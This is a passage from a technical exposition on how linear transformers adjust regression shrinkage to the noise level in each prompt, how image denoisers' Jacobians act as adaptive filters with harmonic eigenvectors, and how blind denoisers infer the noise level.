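The four ω values are products of trained parameters. The query follows the same equations. S, b and λ are sums over the examples, using their values at the start of the layer.

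| Term | What it does to the tokens | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ω_yx | Adds a multiple of b·x to each y | Takes one step of gradient descent towards the least-squares solution |
| ω_xx | Multiplies every x by I + ω_xx S | Evens out the spread of the inputs, so that later steps work better |
| ω_yy | Multiplies every y by 1 + ω_yy λ | Shrinks the answer, if ω_yy is negative |
| ω_xy | Adds a multiple of yb to each x | Changes the size of the next step |

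Gradient descent improves an estimate by repeatedly moving it a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With ω_yx = −1/n, the query's second entry changes from 0 to −b·x/n. Reversing the sign gives the prediction b·x/n, which is the least-squares answer when S = nI. The same step subtracts the fitted value from each example's y, leaving its residual.

Earlier work found that linear transformers trained at one noise level use only ω_yx and ω_xx. This algorithm is called GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that it can converge as fast as Newton's method, which is much more powerful than plain gradient descent. But it has no term that depends on λ, and on prompts with mixed noise it behaves like ridge regression with one constant σ.

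### Measuring noise by the size of the answers

Noise makes the y values larger on average, so λ contains information about σ. Suppose the first layer only rescales, and the second takes a gradient step c times as large as the one above. If S = nI, the prediction is the least-squares answer multiplied by

c(1 + ωλ),

where ω is short for ω_yy.

The average of y² is |β|² + σ², and |β|² is 10 on average because there are ten coefficients with variance 1. With 20 examples, λ is therefore about 20 × 11 = 220 when σ = 1 and 20 × 19 = 380 when σ = 3. With ω = −1/800, the bracket is 0.725 when σ = 1 and 0.525 when σ = 3. A step with c = 1.31 turns these into 0.95 and 0.69, the ideal factors. The shrinkage differs between the two prompts because λ differs, while the parameters stay the same.

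However, this calculation uses average values of λ, and λ also depends on β. A prompt with σ = 1 and |β|² = 18 has a λ of about 380, like a typical prompt with σ = 3, so the network would multiply its answer by 0.69 when the right factor is 0.95. About one prompt in 18 has coefficients at least this large. A nonlinear relation creates a similar problem. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* that linear attention extracts only the linear part, and that the rest adds to the error exactly as noise would.

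Chance variation in the 20 examples also changes λ, so with S = nI and equal numbers of prompts at each noise level, the best choice of c and ω is more cautious. It gives factors of 0.87 and 0.79 at the two average values of λ, and recovers only 31 per cent of the 0.21 lost by using a constant factor.

Reversing the order of the two layers works better. If the gradient step comes first, the y values that enter the second layer are residuals, and β no longer contributes to λ. The average of λ is then 10σ², or 10 at σ = 1 and 90 at σ = 3. The factor is 10 rather than 20 because the ten fitted coefficients absorb half of the noise in the 20 examples. In this order, the best rescaling removes 62 per cent of the avoidable loss.

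Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers in this order can match ridge regression exactly at two noise levels. Their proof assumes that the number of examples, n, grows without limit while the variance of the inputs shrinks as 1/n. Each example then contains almost no signal, so λ measures almost only noise. This removes the problem of large coefficients, which remains with 20 examples and inputs of variance 1.

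Even in that limit, two layers cannot handle a third noise level. The ideal factor there is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.5 at σ = 1 and 0.1 at σ = 3, but the network's factor can only be a straight-line function of σ². The line through these two points gives −0.7 at σ = 5, where the ideal is 0.04, so the answer would have the wrong sign.

### What further layers add

When S is not close to nI, one gradient step leaves part of the signal in the y values. Further steps remove more of it, so later values of λ measure the noise better. The ω_xx term speeds up the removal by evening out the inputs. Several rescalings also multiply together, which produces a curve instead of a straight line.

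The ω_xy term acts by changing the inputs. Vladymyrov and colleagues analyse a layer with only this term, followed by one gradient step. They write y as the least-squares fit plus a residual rᵢ, drop part of the update, which they assume is small, and find that the step is multiplied by 1 + ω_xy Σrᵢ². When ω_xy is negative, larger residuals make the step smaller. This resembles early stopping, the practice of ending gradient descent before it fits the noise.

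The part they drop is not small in their own experiments. The gradient step uses b, and after the first layer b becomes

Σyᵢ(xᵢ + ω_xy yᵢb) = (1 + ω_xy λ)b,

with no approximation. The step therefore depends on λ, which includes the signal, and not only on the residuals. At σ = 1, the signal contributes about 210 to λ and the residuals about 10. At the start of the network, then, the ω_xy term has the same weakness as the rescaling term, and it can respond mainly to noise only after gradient steps have removed most of the signal.

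The ω_xy term also stores a vector in the inputs, which later layers update and reuse. The diagonal model's equations resemble those of gradient descent with momentum, in which each step combines the current gradient with earlier ones, but their coefficients are more complicated. Linear attention can also learn to use momentum through other training procedures. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) first trained a linear attention network to imitate plain gradient descent, then trained it on the true coefficients alone. The network learned the heavy-ball method, a classical form of momentum.

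### Comparison with ridge regression

Vladymyrov and colleagues trained networks of one to seven layers for 200,000 iterations, tested them on 100,000 new prompts, and kept the best of five runs. They compared the networks with three forms of ridge regression. The first uses a single constant σ. The second estimates σ² in each prompt by dividing the sum of squared least-squares residuals by n − 10. The third multiplies this estimate by a tuned number and caps it at a tuned maximum. The table gives the squared error of each method minus that of ridge regression with the true σ.

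| Method | σ is 1 or 3 | σ is 1, 3 or 5 | σ anywhere from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.222 | 0.422 | 0.344 |
| Diagonal, 2 layers | 0.201 | 0.246 | 0.242 |
| Diagonal, 4 layers | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Diagonal, 7 layers | 0.018 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Full matrices, 7 layers | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| Ridge, constant σ | 0.222 | 0.422 | 0.365 |
| Ridge, estimated σ | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
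| Ridge, tuned estimate | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.049 |

The seven-layer networks match or beat even the tuned baseline, although, unlike ridge regression, they cannot invert a matrix. An iterative version of the second baseline, which also avoids matrix inversion, needed about 100 iterations to converge. The two-layer networks do little better than assuming a constant σ when σ is 1 or 3. When σ ranged from 0 to 5, Vladymyrov and colleagues found that two-layer networks fitted only one noise level in the middle of the range. The good results require at least three or four layers, so the two-layer solution they prove exists does not explain them.

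A network can beat these baselines without being optimal. If σ can only be 1 or 3, a statistician who knows this can compare the probability of the residuals under each value. With S = nI, this test would pick the wrong value in only about 1 per cent of prompts, and ridge regression with the chosen σ would be very close to the ideal. The baselines in the table do not use the information that σ has only two possible values, but training can build it into the network's parameters.

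For networks trained on σ = 1 and σ = 3, Vladymyrov and colleagues also measured the error at other noise levels. The network with full matrices had lower error than the diagonal one at the training levels but higher error at the others. Neither network is guaranteed to be accurate at new noise levels, because each layer only adds and multiplies, and such a formula can be badly wrong outside the range it was fitted to. In the two-layer example with ω = −1/800, the factor reaches zero at a σ of about 5.5 and is negative beyond that.

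A more specific test would keep the noise low and make the coefficients larger than in training. If the network estimates noise partly from the size of the answers, it should then shrink its predictions too much. Vladymyrov and colleagues do not report such a test. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* did scale the coefficients, but for a transformer trained without noise. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006 at the original scale, 0.0016 when the coefficients doubled and 0.0278 when they tripled. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems was inaccurate on unfamiliar targets, while the precision of a fixed number of gradient-descent steps did not change. These failures suggest that a transformer can perform well on its training distribution without learning a general algorithm.

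### What the parameters establish

Reading an algorithm from parameters means rewriting a trained network's equations until they match a procedure people already understand. This goes further than the Jacobian because it describes the steps between input and output. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, applied the method to a linear transformer trained to fill in missing blocks of matrices. They expanded the layers algebraically and found the same update rule in three computational settings, and could then prove how fast it converges.

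Matching the parameters is harder, since different parameters can give the same function. For example, doubling P and halving Q doesn't change the output of a linear attention layer. This rescaling doesn't change the four ω values either, because each is the product of an entry of P and an entry of Q. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) notes that parameters are not unique when it compares a hand-constructed solution with a trained transformer.

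The parameters support a weaker conclusion about the noise adjustment than the equations might suggest. In a four-layer network with full matrices, the trained P and Q were mostly diagonal, with some additional structure, so the diagonal model is a reasonable guide to the full one, but Vladymyrov and colleagues believe the two are not identical. Their analysis also takes the terms one or two at a time, which shows what each can do when the others are absent but does not measure how much each contributes to a trained seven-layer network.

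GD++ is the diagonal model without ω_yy and ω_xy. At seven layers, with σ of 1 or 3, the loss is 0.222 without these terms and 0.018 with them, so at least one of them is necessary for the lower loss. But this comparison removes both terms together and uses separately trained networks. Deleting a single term from a trained network would be a more direct causal test. The equations show how the network can adjust to noise, and the losses show that it does, but it is still unknown how much of the adjustment comes from rescaling and how much from the step size.

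### Softmax attention and other mechanisms

Transformers with standard components can also adapt to the noise in a prompt. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, trained one on prompts with a noise level of σ = 0.1 or 0.5. With 20 examples, it came close to the lowest possible error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any single setting. Transformers trained at only one level did well at that level and worse at the other.

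Bai and colleagues describe another way a transformer could do this. It could fit several ridge regressions to part of the examples, test them on the rest, and use the one with the smallest error. They construct parameters that carry out this procedure and prove that it is nearly optimal, but they do not show that their trained transformer uses it. A network that rescales its answers could have similar losses, so we cannot tell from the losses alone which explanation is correct.

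Softmax attention divides by a sum, which linear attention does not. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, construct softmax layers that divide each gradient by the current loss before taking the step. A softmax can do this because their loss is a sum of exponentials, one for each example, and a softmax divides by a sum of that form. They also prove that training one layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent leads to this normalised form. Division could in principle help a network produce a curve like n/(n + σ²), which a linear transformer has to approximate with products. But Zhang and Cao study classification with error-free labels, so their network has no noise to estimate.

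In other softmax models, training stores the noise level in the parameters. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) trained a single layer to clean up points from several clusters, always with a noise variance of 0.1. One trained number sets how sharply the softmax favours the most similar examples. The formula for clusters with no spread sets this number to the inverse of the noise variance, which is 10, but training produced 5.1 for clusters with a variance of 0.02. Because the number stays fixed after training, it suits one noise level, and adapting to others requires a calculation such as the one with λ.

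### Noise that differs between examples

When the examples in one prompt differ in reliability, a single shrinkage factor is not enough. Ideally, the model would weight each example in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance, as with the two thermometers. *Near Optimal Heteroscedastic Regression with Symbiotic Learning* (2023) studies noise whose variance depends on the input in an unknown way. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the noise of each example and refitting the coefficients with the new weights. The problem is harder when the variance follows no such pattern, because a single residual gives little information about the variance of that example's noise. *Linear Regression with Heteroskedastic Errors* proves that accurate estimates are still possible with one observation from each source, if enough sources have small errors.

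A linear transformer cannot weight examples in this way. Each of its layers applies the same matrix to every example and computes that matrix from sums over all of them, so the prediction depends on the original examples only through S, b and λ. When the noise level is the same throughout the prompt, these sums are enough to compute the ideal estimate. But two prompts can have the same sums even if the large residuals are concentrated in a few examples in one prompt and spread evenly in the other. The network must give both the same answer, while the ideal rule would discount the few bad examples in the first.

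Gated linear attention partly removes this restriction. The network reads the examples in order, and at each it multiplies what it has accumulated so far by a gate, a number or list of numbers computed from that example. In *Gating is Weighting*, Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025) prove that one such layer can perform a step of gradient descent in which every example has its own weighting. An example's weighting is the product of all the gates after it. If the gates following the first, second and third examples are 1, 0.5 and 1, the examples' weightings are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

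With single gates between 0 and 1, an early example can therefore never count more than a later one, and the layer cannot discount a noisy example in the middle of a prompt without discounting everything before it. Li and colleagues apply the method to a problem where the noise level is constant but some examples follow a different β from the query, so the weightings reflect how relevant each example is.

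*Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) tested a trained transformer on prompts in which only some answers contained noise. The transformer was more stable than the baseline methods, especially when the noise was strong, but this does not show whether it identified the noisy examples. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) describes a calculation that would identify them. The network gives a token less weight the more that token disagrees with the current estimate, then recomputes the estimate with the new weights.

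### When the adjustment appears in training

Vladymyrov and colleagues report results only for fully trained networks, so they show how predictions change from layer to layer but not when in training the networks learn to adjust to noise. In GD++, the predictions suit noisy prompts in early layers and cleaner prompts in later ones, as expected of gradient descent that starts from zero. The diagonal network begins the same way, then improves sharply at low noise. The network with full matrices improves first on low-noise prompts. These changes across layers do not reveal the order in which the networks learn, because training changes all layers at once.

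The theory of training covers simpler cases. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) solves the training equations for a linear transformer that learns in-context regression. The network learns separate patterns of variation in the inputs one after another, and the loss stays flat for long periods between sudden drops. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses a softmax layer with two attention heads trained at a noise variance of 0.1 and divides its training into three phases. In the first, the parameters grow exponentially but remain so small that the loss hardly falls. When the noise level is constant, a network can learn the right amount of shrinkage without measuring the noise in each prompt, so these results do not describe how a network learns to adjust to that noise.

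It is plausible that the network first learns regression with a constant amount of shrinkage and later learns to adjust the shrinkage to each prompt's noise. Always predicting zero has an expected squared error of 10, and ridge regression with a constant σ comes within 0.22 of the ideal when σ is 1 or 3. Learning regression therefore removes nearly all of the avoidable error, and adjusting to the noise can remove only the last 0.22. The adjustment also works better once the network can compute residuals. One could check this order by recording the four ω values of each layer, and the error at each noise level, throughout training.

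## The filters an image denoiser builds for each image

The linear transformer needed only one amount of shrinkage for each prompt. An image denoiser has to weight the neighbours separately for every pixel, because neighbours that are good evidence about one pixel can be bad evidence about the next. Nearby pixels in a clear sky all have almost the same clean value, but at the edge of a roof only those on the same side do. Mohan and colleagues used the Jacobian to find which neighbours their bias-free networks rely on. In such a network, each row of the Jacobian lists the weights that combine the noisy pixels into one denoised pixel.

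### Rows as filters

Mohan and colleagues trained bias-free versions of four convolutional architectures on 400 photographs, including DnCNN and UNet, which processes the image at several resolutions. They picked a few pixels in test images and plotted the row for each one as a picture. In a smooth region, the row averages over a patch around the pixel. Near an edge, the patch stops at the edge. The weightings in each plotted row sum to one, although some are negative. All four architectures behaved this way.

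The filters widen when the noise gets stronger, as they should. Averaging n pixels with the same clean value leaves a noise variance of σ²/n. A wider patch also includes pixels with different clean values, which adds an error that does not depend on σ. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the average of 25 pixels has a noise variance of 4 when σ = 10 and 100 when σ = 50. At the higher noise level, it is worth including more pixels even if their clean values are a few grey levels off. Unlike the Wiener filter, which widens everywhere, the networks' filters still stop at the boundary of a region, so two pixels on opposite sides of an edge get very different filters.

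### The same matrix as a set of patterns

The denoiser's Jacobian for a 40 × 40 image has 1,600 rows, so a few plotted rows are only examples. Its eigenvectors describe all the rows together. Suppose an image has four pixels with an edge in the middle, and the denoiser averages the two pixels on each side. The first two rows of the Jacobian are then (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the last two are (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), so the input (10, 12, 30, 32) becomes (11, 11, 31, 31). The matrix leaves the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) unchanged, so their eigenvalues are 1. It maps (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) to zero, so their eigenvalues are 0.

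With weaker noise, the denoiser can keep half of each difference. The last two eigenvalues rise to 0.5, the first row becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), and the output is (10.5, 11.5, 30.5, 31.5). Narrowing the filters is therefore the same change as retaining more patterns.

Mohan and colleagues applied the singular value decomposition to the denoiser's Jacobian. This splits the matrix into pairs of input and output patterns, each with a gain. On ten 40 × 40 pixel photographs with noise of σ = 50, most gains were close to zero. Where the gain was not negligible, the input and output patterns were nearly the same, so the Jacobian was approximately symmetric and these patterns were close to its eigenvectors. Patterns with large gains looked like features of the photograph, while those with gains near zero looked like noise.

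The sum of the squared gains measures how much noise gets through, in units of σ². In the four-pixel example, this sum is 2 when the denoiser averages each pair and 2.5 when it keeps half of each difference. Mohan and colleagues call the sum the effective dimension, d, and found it roughly proportional to 1/σ. The retained patterns contained almost all of the clean image at every noise level from 10 to 100, so most of the squared error was noise that got through, σ²d. When σ doubles, d roughly halves, so the squared error roughly doubles, whereas it would quadruple with a fixed set of patterns. The sets are also nested, since more than 95 per cent of what the network retains at a high noise level lies within the set for a low one.

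### Eigenvalues as shrinkage factors

The eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of a symmetric matrix are at right angles to each other. Kadkhodaie and colleagues use them to write the output of a bias-free denoiser as

f(y) = Σ λₖ(y) (eₖ(y)·y) eₖ(y).

The product eₖ·y is the amount of pattern k in the noisy image, and the denoiser multiplies that amount by the eigenvalue λₖ. In the simplest classical methods, the designer fixes the patterns and only the shrinkage factors adapt to the image, whereas here both depend on y.

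A formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate shows why training favours a Jacobian with few large eigenvalues. For Gaussian noise and an image of N pixels, the expected squared error equals the average of

2σ² Σ λₖ + |y − f(y)|² − σ²N,

which does not contain the clean image. Keeping a pattern adds to the first term, and removing it adds to the second. For a single pattern with clean amount c and a fixed factor λ, the noisy amount has average square c² + σ². The part that depends on λ is then 2σ²λ + (1 − λ)²(c² + σ²), which is smallest at λ = c²/(c² + σ²), the shrinkage factor from the first section. A denoiser therefore does well if it can describe each image with a few patterns, but the formula does not determine which patterns a network will learn.

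### Eigenvalues as remaining uncertainty

For the best possible denoiser, the eigenvalues also measure how uncertain each part of the estimate is. The derivation is short for a single clean value x with distribution p(x). Let g be the bell curve of the noise. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate from a reading y averages all possible clean values in proportion to p(x)g(y − x):

f(y) = ∫ x p(x) g(y − x) dx / ∫ p(x) g(y − x) dx.

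Only g depends on y, and its derivative is g(y − x) times (x − y)/σ². Write E[·|y] for the average over clean values given the reading. Differentiating the fraction gives

f′(y) = (E[x(x − y)|y] − E[x|y] E[x − y|y])/σ².

The terms that contain y cancel, which leaves

f′(y) = (E[x²|y] − E[x|y]²)/σ² = Var(x|y)/σ².

Applying the same steps to a whole image gives the formula from the first section, J(y) = Cov(x|y)/σ², where Cov(x|y) is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one. If a pattern has eigenvalue λ, the variance of its amount given the noisy image is λσ². The expected squared error is the sum of these variances averaged over noisy images, which equals σ² times the average sum of the eigenvalues.

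The added noise is equally strong in every direction, so the noisy image measures the amount of each pattern with reliability 1/σ². The final estimate has reliability 1/(λσ²), and dividing the image's reliability by this gives λ. When signal and noise are Gaussian, the eigenvalue is thus the share of the total reliability that comes from the noisy image. An eigenvalue near zero means that prior knowledge, combined with the rest of the image, almost fixes the amount of that pattern. The denoiser follows the noisy input most closely in the directions with the largest eigenvalues, where its estimate is least certain.

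Manor and Michaeli (2023), in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, use this result to display the uncertainty in denoised images. They add a small multiple of a random pattern to the noisy image, measure how the output changes, and use that change as the next pattern. Repeating this converges to the top eigenvector without storing the matrix. On noisy faces, the resulting patterns change the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips or how far the mouth is open. They also prove that higher derivatives of the denoiser determine the shape of the uncertainty, for example whether it is lopsided or has two peaks.

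An eigenvalue can exceed one if the signal is not Gaussian, so it cannot always be interpreted as a share. In the earlier example with clean values of ±1, the best estimate at σ = 0.5 is tanh(4y), which has a slope of 4 at y = 0. A reading of zero leaves both values equally likely, so the remaining variance is 4 × 0.25 = 1, four times the noise variance. Small changes in the reading near zero have a large effect on the estimate, which is 0.38 for a reading of 0.1.

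Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, found eigenvalues above 1 in a trained network. They built the denoiser from the gradient of a single function, which makes its Jacobian exactly symmetric. For a small photograph with noise of σ = 50, the three largest eigenvalues were 2.71, 2.16 and 2.03, and they belonged to large-scale features of the image. Eigenvalues above 1 amplify features instead of shrinking them, so "shrinkage factor" is only a loose description of a network's eigenvalues.

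Trained networks also satisfy the covariance formula only approximately. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (Hen, Tirer and colleagues, 2025) found clear asymmetry and negative eigenvalues in the Jacobian of a denoiser trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It found the same faults in a small network trained on artificial data, for which the ideal Jacobian could also be computed. Training compares outputs with clean images, so it does not directly correct the slopes. Mohan and colleagues found near-symmetry, but they compared only the patterns with non-negligible gains, so the two results are compatible. For a real network, λσ² is therefore a rough guide to the uncertainty, and a negative eigenvalue cannot be interpreted as a variance.

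### Oscillating patterns in faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a bias-free UNet with 7.6 million parameters on 100,000 photographs of faces, each 80 × 80 pixels. They then computed the eigenvectors for a noisy test face with σ = 0.15 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The eigenvectors oscillate both along the contours of the face and inside its smooth regions, and those with smaller eigenvalues oscillate faster. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Most of the clean face lay in the few patterns with large eigenvalues, so the denoiser could remove the others and lose little of the face.

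Such patterns could be the right ones for faces. If the similarity of two pixels in a smooth region depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors of the region's covariance matrix are approximately sine waves. By the covariance formula, a perfect denoiser would then have harmonic eigenvectors too. Nobody knows the best denoiser for faces, so this experiment cannot show whether the network produces these patterns because they are correct or because it is biased toward them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore trained networks on artificial images for which theory gives at least part of the best solution.

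### Smooth contours, where harmonic patterns are best

In the first kind of artificial image, a contour separates two regions of gradually changing brightness. Kadkhodaie and colleagues produce the contour and the brightness of each region by smoothing random numbers, and a number α sets how smooth the results are. Earlier mathematical work had established how fast the best denoiser's error on such images falls as the noise decreases, and had shown that a denoiser can reach this rate by using patterns called bandlets. Bandlets oscillate slowly along contours and inside regions but change sharply across contours.

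In the best bandlet basis, the squared amounts of the patterns, ranked from largest to smallest, fall in proportion to 1/k^(α+1). A denoiser should keep roughly those patterns whose squared amount exceeds the noise variance σ². Suppose α = 3 and the squared amounts are 1/k⁴. With σ² = 1/10,000, the denoiser keeps 10 patterns. These patterns let through noise of 10/10,000 = 0.001, and the discarded patterns add an error of about 0.0003. If σ halves, the denoiser keeps about 14 patterns and the surviving noise falls to 0.00035. The error falls by a factor of 2.8, less than the factor of 4 for a fixed set of patterns, because weaker noise makes more patterns worth keeping.

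In general, the squared error is proportional to σ^(2α/(α+1)). A logarithmic plot of output quality against input quality is then a straight line with slope α/(α + 1), which is 0.75 for α = 3 and 0.8 for α = 4. Mohan and colleagues found that the squared error for photographs is proportional to σ, which corresponds to a slope of 0.5.

UNets trained on 100,000 of these images had slopes close to the theoretical optimum at each smoothness tested. A smaller convolutional network that kept the same resolution throughout, trained on 40 × 40 images, also matched the optimal slopes. The eigenvectors resembled bandlets but followed the shapes more flexibly, and they were more localised on less smooth contours. The slopes measure only how fast the error falls, so the networks' error could still be larger than the best denoiser's by a constant factor.

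An adaptive denoiser works partly because the patterns it can use are well restricted. The ideal pattern for a clean image x is x itself, scaled to unit length, since a single number then describes the whole image. But the denoiser has only the noisy image y, and if it uses y as its pattern, it returns y unchanged. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore compare the networks with methods that choose their basis from a limited collection of patterns. If the collection is small enough, noise rarely leads to a bad choice, and the error falls as fast as if the method had chosen the basis from the clean image.

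### Disks, where they are superfluous

The second kind of image shows a disk on a plain background. Only five properties vary: the disk's horizontal and vertical position, its radius, its brightness and the background's brightness. When the noise is weak, the clean image must be close to the images produced by slightly changing these properties. The ideal Jacobian therefore has five eigenvalues near 1 and the other 6,395 near 0, and the ideal denoiser's squared error is 5σ².

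Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a UNet on 100,000 images of disks. At σ = 0.04, its first five eigenvectors closely matched the ideal ones. The next five eigenvectors, which oscillated along the edge of the disk and across the background, also had non-negligible eigenvalues, although the ideal denoiser would have removed them. As the noise decreased, the number of non-zero eigenvalues grew, so the error fell more slowly than σ².

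The disk images form a curved set, so five patterns are enough only when the noise is very weak. Two other datasets have less curvature or none. One pattern is enough for the first, which shows a single face at different levels of overall brightness, and two are enough for the second, which contains sine waves that differ only in phase and intensity. A smaller convolutional network trained on each dataset also kept unnecessary harmonic patterns. With the single face, its error fell at the right rate over most noise levels but stayed above the optimum.

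Incomplete training may explain why any superfluous patterns survive. The noise levels in training ranged from 0 to 1, and strong noise dominates the squared error, so a small leak at σ = 0.04 adds little to the total. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a similar reason for part of the excess error with the single face. But incomplete training does not explain why the leaked patterns were harmonic and, in the disk images, followed the disk's edge. A superfluous pattern with factor λ adds λ²σ² to the error whatever it looks like, so the training objective does not favor harmonic patterns over unstructured ones.

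### Shuffled faces

For the last dataset, Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of all 100,000 faces in the same random order. The best possible denoiser would have the same error as before, because it could put the pixels back in order, denoise the face and shuffle the result. But neighbouring pixels now come from unrelated parts of the face, so averaging over neighbours is useless. The network trained on shuffled faces had a much higher error and a much lower slope, and its eigenvalues decreased more slowly.

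When Kadkhodaie and colleagues reversed the shuffling to view the eigenvectors, the patterns still oscillated and followed the features of the face, though they were noisier and less well aligned than those of the ordinary network. Small convolutional filters cannot easily produce smooth waves across pixels scattered over the image, so the statistics of faces must account for much of this structure. The experiment shows that the network depends on the order of the pixels to denoise well, but also that harmonic eigenvectors do not prove a preference built into the network.

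### Why success and failure both matter

An inductive bias towards harmonic patterns that follow contours predicts both the optimal rate on smooth contours and the superfluous waves on disks. A network flexible enough to learn any basis would also succeed on smooth contours, but there would be no reason to expect the waves. Bad training would account for excess error on the disks, but not for the optimal rate on the contours. The inductive bias also fits the finding that networks trained on separate sets of faces learn nearly the same function.

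These tests do not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training procedure. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats the two as complementary: the architecture limits which functions are possible, and the optimiser determines which of them the network learns. The paper keeps the architecture fixed because controlled comparisons between architectures are delicate.

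### Comparing larger image generators

Diffusion image generators start from random noise and use a denoiser to remove it in many small steps. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras compared three such denoisers trained on ImageNet: a small one, an extra-large one, and an extra-large one trained with an additional objective. They computed the ten largest eigenvalues for 100 images at each of 19 noise levels. Models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, especially at high and medium noise levels. The models' denoising errors did not distinguish them. All three are transformers, and *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports that earlier work found no obvious regularities in the eigenvectors of transformer denoisers.

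Denoisers with similar errors can have different eigenvalues because a slope can change a lot in places that contribute little to the average error. In the example with clean values of ±1 and σ = 0.5, replacing the ideal tanh(4y) with tanh(2y) halves the slope at zero but raises the squared error only from 0.069 to 0.082, because few readings fall near zero. A generator may be more sensitive to the difference, since it starts from pure noise and can end at any of many possible images. Graikos and colleagues similarly suggest that small changes in the input lead to very different images in the better models, while the small model turns all nearby inputs into similar images.

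To test whether the eigenvalues matter, they changed the training of the small model in two ways. The first change makes the output respond more strongly in the direction of the model's own error. After the model makes a prediction, the training procedure moves the noisy input slightly in the direction from the prediction to the clean image. The model then has to produce the clean image from this new input, which it can do only if the small change in the input causes a much larger change in the output.

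The covariance formula explains why this mainly raises the top eigenvalues. An ideal denoiser's average squared error along an eigenvector is proportional to the eigenvalue, so its error tends to point along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The second change adds random noise to the input but keeps the same clean image as the target, which makes the output less sensitive to changes in random directions.

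The table gives the results after 400,000 training steps. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. "Gain" is the ratio of the desired response to the current one.

| Change to training | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 59.78 |
| Stronger response along the error, gain 2 | 59.86 |
| Stronger response along the error, gain 3 | 58.88 |
| Stronger response along the error, gain 5 | 54.43 |
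| Stronger response along the error, gain 10 | 56.75 |
| Gain 5, using the whole error instead of its largest 5 per cent | 59.14 |
| Weaker response to random changes, strength 0.1 | 56.07 |
| Weaker response to random changes, strength 1 | 63.19 |
| Both, gain 5 and strength 0.1 | 52.43 |

The first change raised the eigenvalues and, at a gain of 5, clearly improved the images. It also improved the FID of a larger transformer from 41.12 to 36.82 and that of a UNet from 60.76 to 55.10. The benefit is smaller with guidance, a common technique that pushes each image towards its requested category. With strong guidance and only 20 denoising steps, the two changes together improved the small model's FID from 13.04 to 12.34.

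The experiment goes further than the comparison of finished models because it changes the training and measures the effects, but it does not isolate the top eigenvalues as the cause. The second change improved the images at a strength of 0.1 without altering the ten largest eigenvalues. The first change gives the model more training on inputs that already contain some information about the clean image, which could help for other reasons. Graikos and colleagues point out that a model could have a very large eigenvalue and still generate poor images, for instance if it had memorised a few images for each category.

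### How the network selects its patterns

Kadkhodaie and colleagues recognise the harmonic patterns that networks are biased towards by looking at the eigenvectors. They state that these patterns are more general than bandlets, which have a formal definition, but they do not formally define the class themselves. Without a definition of the class, nobody can calculate how much of a given Jacobian belongs to it, or predict how far a network will fall short of the optimum on a new kind of image.

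The mechanism is also unknown. A convolution applies the same filter at every pixel, so its eigenvectors are sine waves that run across the whole image, apart from effects at the border. If all rectifiers stayed on for every input, the layers would combine into one convolution with the same waves for every image. The network therefore needs the rectifiers to fit the waves to contours, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues concluded.

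This conclusion identifies the components involved but not the calculation they perform. For a 40 × 40 image, DnCNN has nearly 2 million rectifiers, and the Jacobian shows only the combined effect of all their settings. The Jacobian does not show which rectifiers respond to an edge, how their responses stop a filter at that edge several layers later, or which rectifiers widen the filter as noise increases.

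## How a denoiser judges the noise level without being told

A blind denoiser receives only a noisy image. The networks of Mohan and colleagues are blind, yet their filters widen as the noise gets stronger, so the noisy pixels must contain enough information about σ. The linear transformer had to separate noise from signal with only 20 examples. An image has thousands of pixels, which makes the problem much easier, at least in theory.

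### Averaging over the possible noise levels

When σ is known, the best output is an average over the possible clean images, as the previous section showed. When σ is unknown, the average also runs over noise levels. Let f_σ(y) be the best denoiser for a known σ, and let p(σ|y) be the probability of that noise level given the image. The best blind denoiser is then

f(y) = Σ p(σ|y) f_σ(y),

with an integral in place of the sum if σ can take any value in a range. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, derive this formula and use Bayes' rule to find p(σ|y). A noise level is probable if it was common in training and if it makes an image like y likely.

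The blind denoiser does badly when it has only one pixel. In the first section's example, with signal power 4, a reading of 5 should become 4 if the noise variance is 1 and 0.5 if it is 36. If both variances are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.24 that the variance is 1, so the best blind output is 0.24 × 4 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 1.34. This is too low by 2.66 if the variance is 1 and too high by 0.84 if it is 36.

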